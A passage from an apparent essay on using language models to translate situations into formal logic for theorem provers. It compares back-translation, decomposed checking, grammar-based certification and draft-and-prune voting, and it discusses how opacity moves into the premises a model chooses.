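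Some researchers have a model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that the second translation can hide mistakes in the first. This could happen with Singh's formula for a well-formed maxim, which should express that the circumstances don't contain the goal but doesn't. A model might go by the formula's name and report the intended meaning anyway.

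Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, break the problem into smaller checks that need no reference answer. Language models check whether each symbol stands for something in the source, whether each formula matches its sentence, whether the translation covers every claim, and whether the conclusion follows. A model then repairs the parts that fail. On a set of ordinary English inferences, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the final translations, but only 63.3% were both accepted by Isabelle and rated faithful by a separate judge.

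One repair added the premise that x is human, which was not in the source, and the judge that checks individual statements did not flag it. That premise was plausible, but so is "the patient is competent", and adding it could reverse the verdict on the feverish patient.

The separate judge was unreliable. Measured against human annotations on the same kind of problem, it accepted 39.2% of unfaithful translations and rejected 16.4% of faithful ones. Among the translations that people checked by hand, repairs fixed 16% and spoiled 8%, raising the share that were correct from 44% to 52%.

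*FOL-Proof* (2026) replaces the judge with a grammar of English, from which a program derives the possible readings of a sentence. The program certifies a formula equivalent to one of these readings, and it can abstain when the check is inconclusive. The certificate is reliable only if the readings are correct, and it doesn't show which one the speaker meant. "Every borrower lied to a lender" could mean that they all lied to the same lender or that each lied to some lender, not necessarily the same one. If the grammar allows both readings, the program would certify a formula for either.

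Another option is to make many translations and discard the bad ones. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several plans and a translation for each. It removes any translation that leaves no possible answer or more than one, then takes a majority vote among the rest. With GPT-4, this method correctly answered 78.43% of questions from a law school admission test, compared with 53.25% for the best earlier translation method.

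Each question on that test has one correct answer. In a moral dilemma, both acts may be permissible, and this method would discard a translation that correctly implied this. A vote also can't restore a fact that every translation left out.

### Where the opacity goes

When a learned model translates a situation into logic, the premises become hard to explain instead of the verdict. People can read the premises and follow the proof from them, but they still can't see why the model chose them. They are least likely to notice what it omitted. Comparing the formulas with an English description will not reveal that the hospital is missing if the description never mentioned it.

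The bank can apply the cue tests described earlier to the model's list of facts. If adding a manager's opinion to the file changes the facts the model lists about the borrower, the opinion has influenced the model in a way that the proof would not show. Comparing two lists of facts is also easier than deciding whether a long chain of thought acknowledges a cue.

The people involved may notice omissions that no test was designed to find. A bank could show the maxim and the premises to both the borrower and the lender before running the prover, and let each write a corrected version. If the prover returns the same verdict for both versions, their disagreement about the facts doesn't affect the verdict. If the verdicts differ, the bank can restore one disputed line at a time until it finds the ones that change the verdict. Someone would still have to decide which version of those lines is right,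 and for a line such as "when my name is John Doe", that decision is itself a moral judgement.
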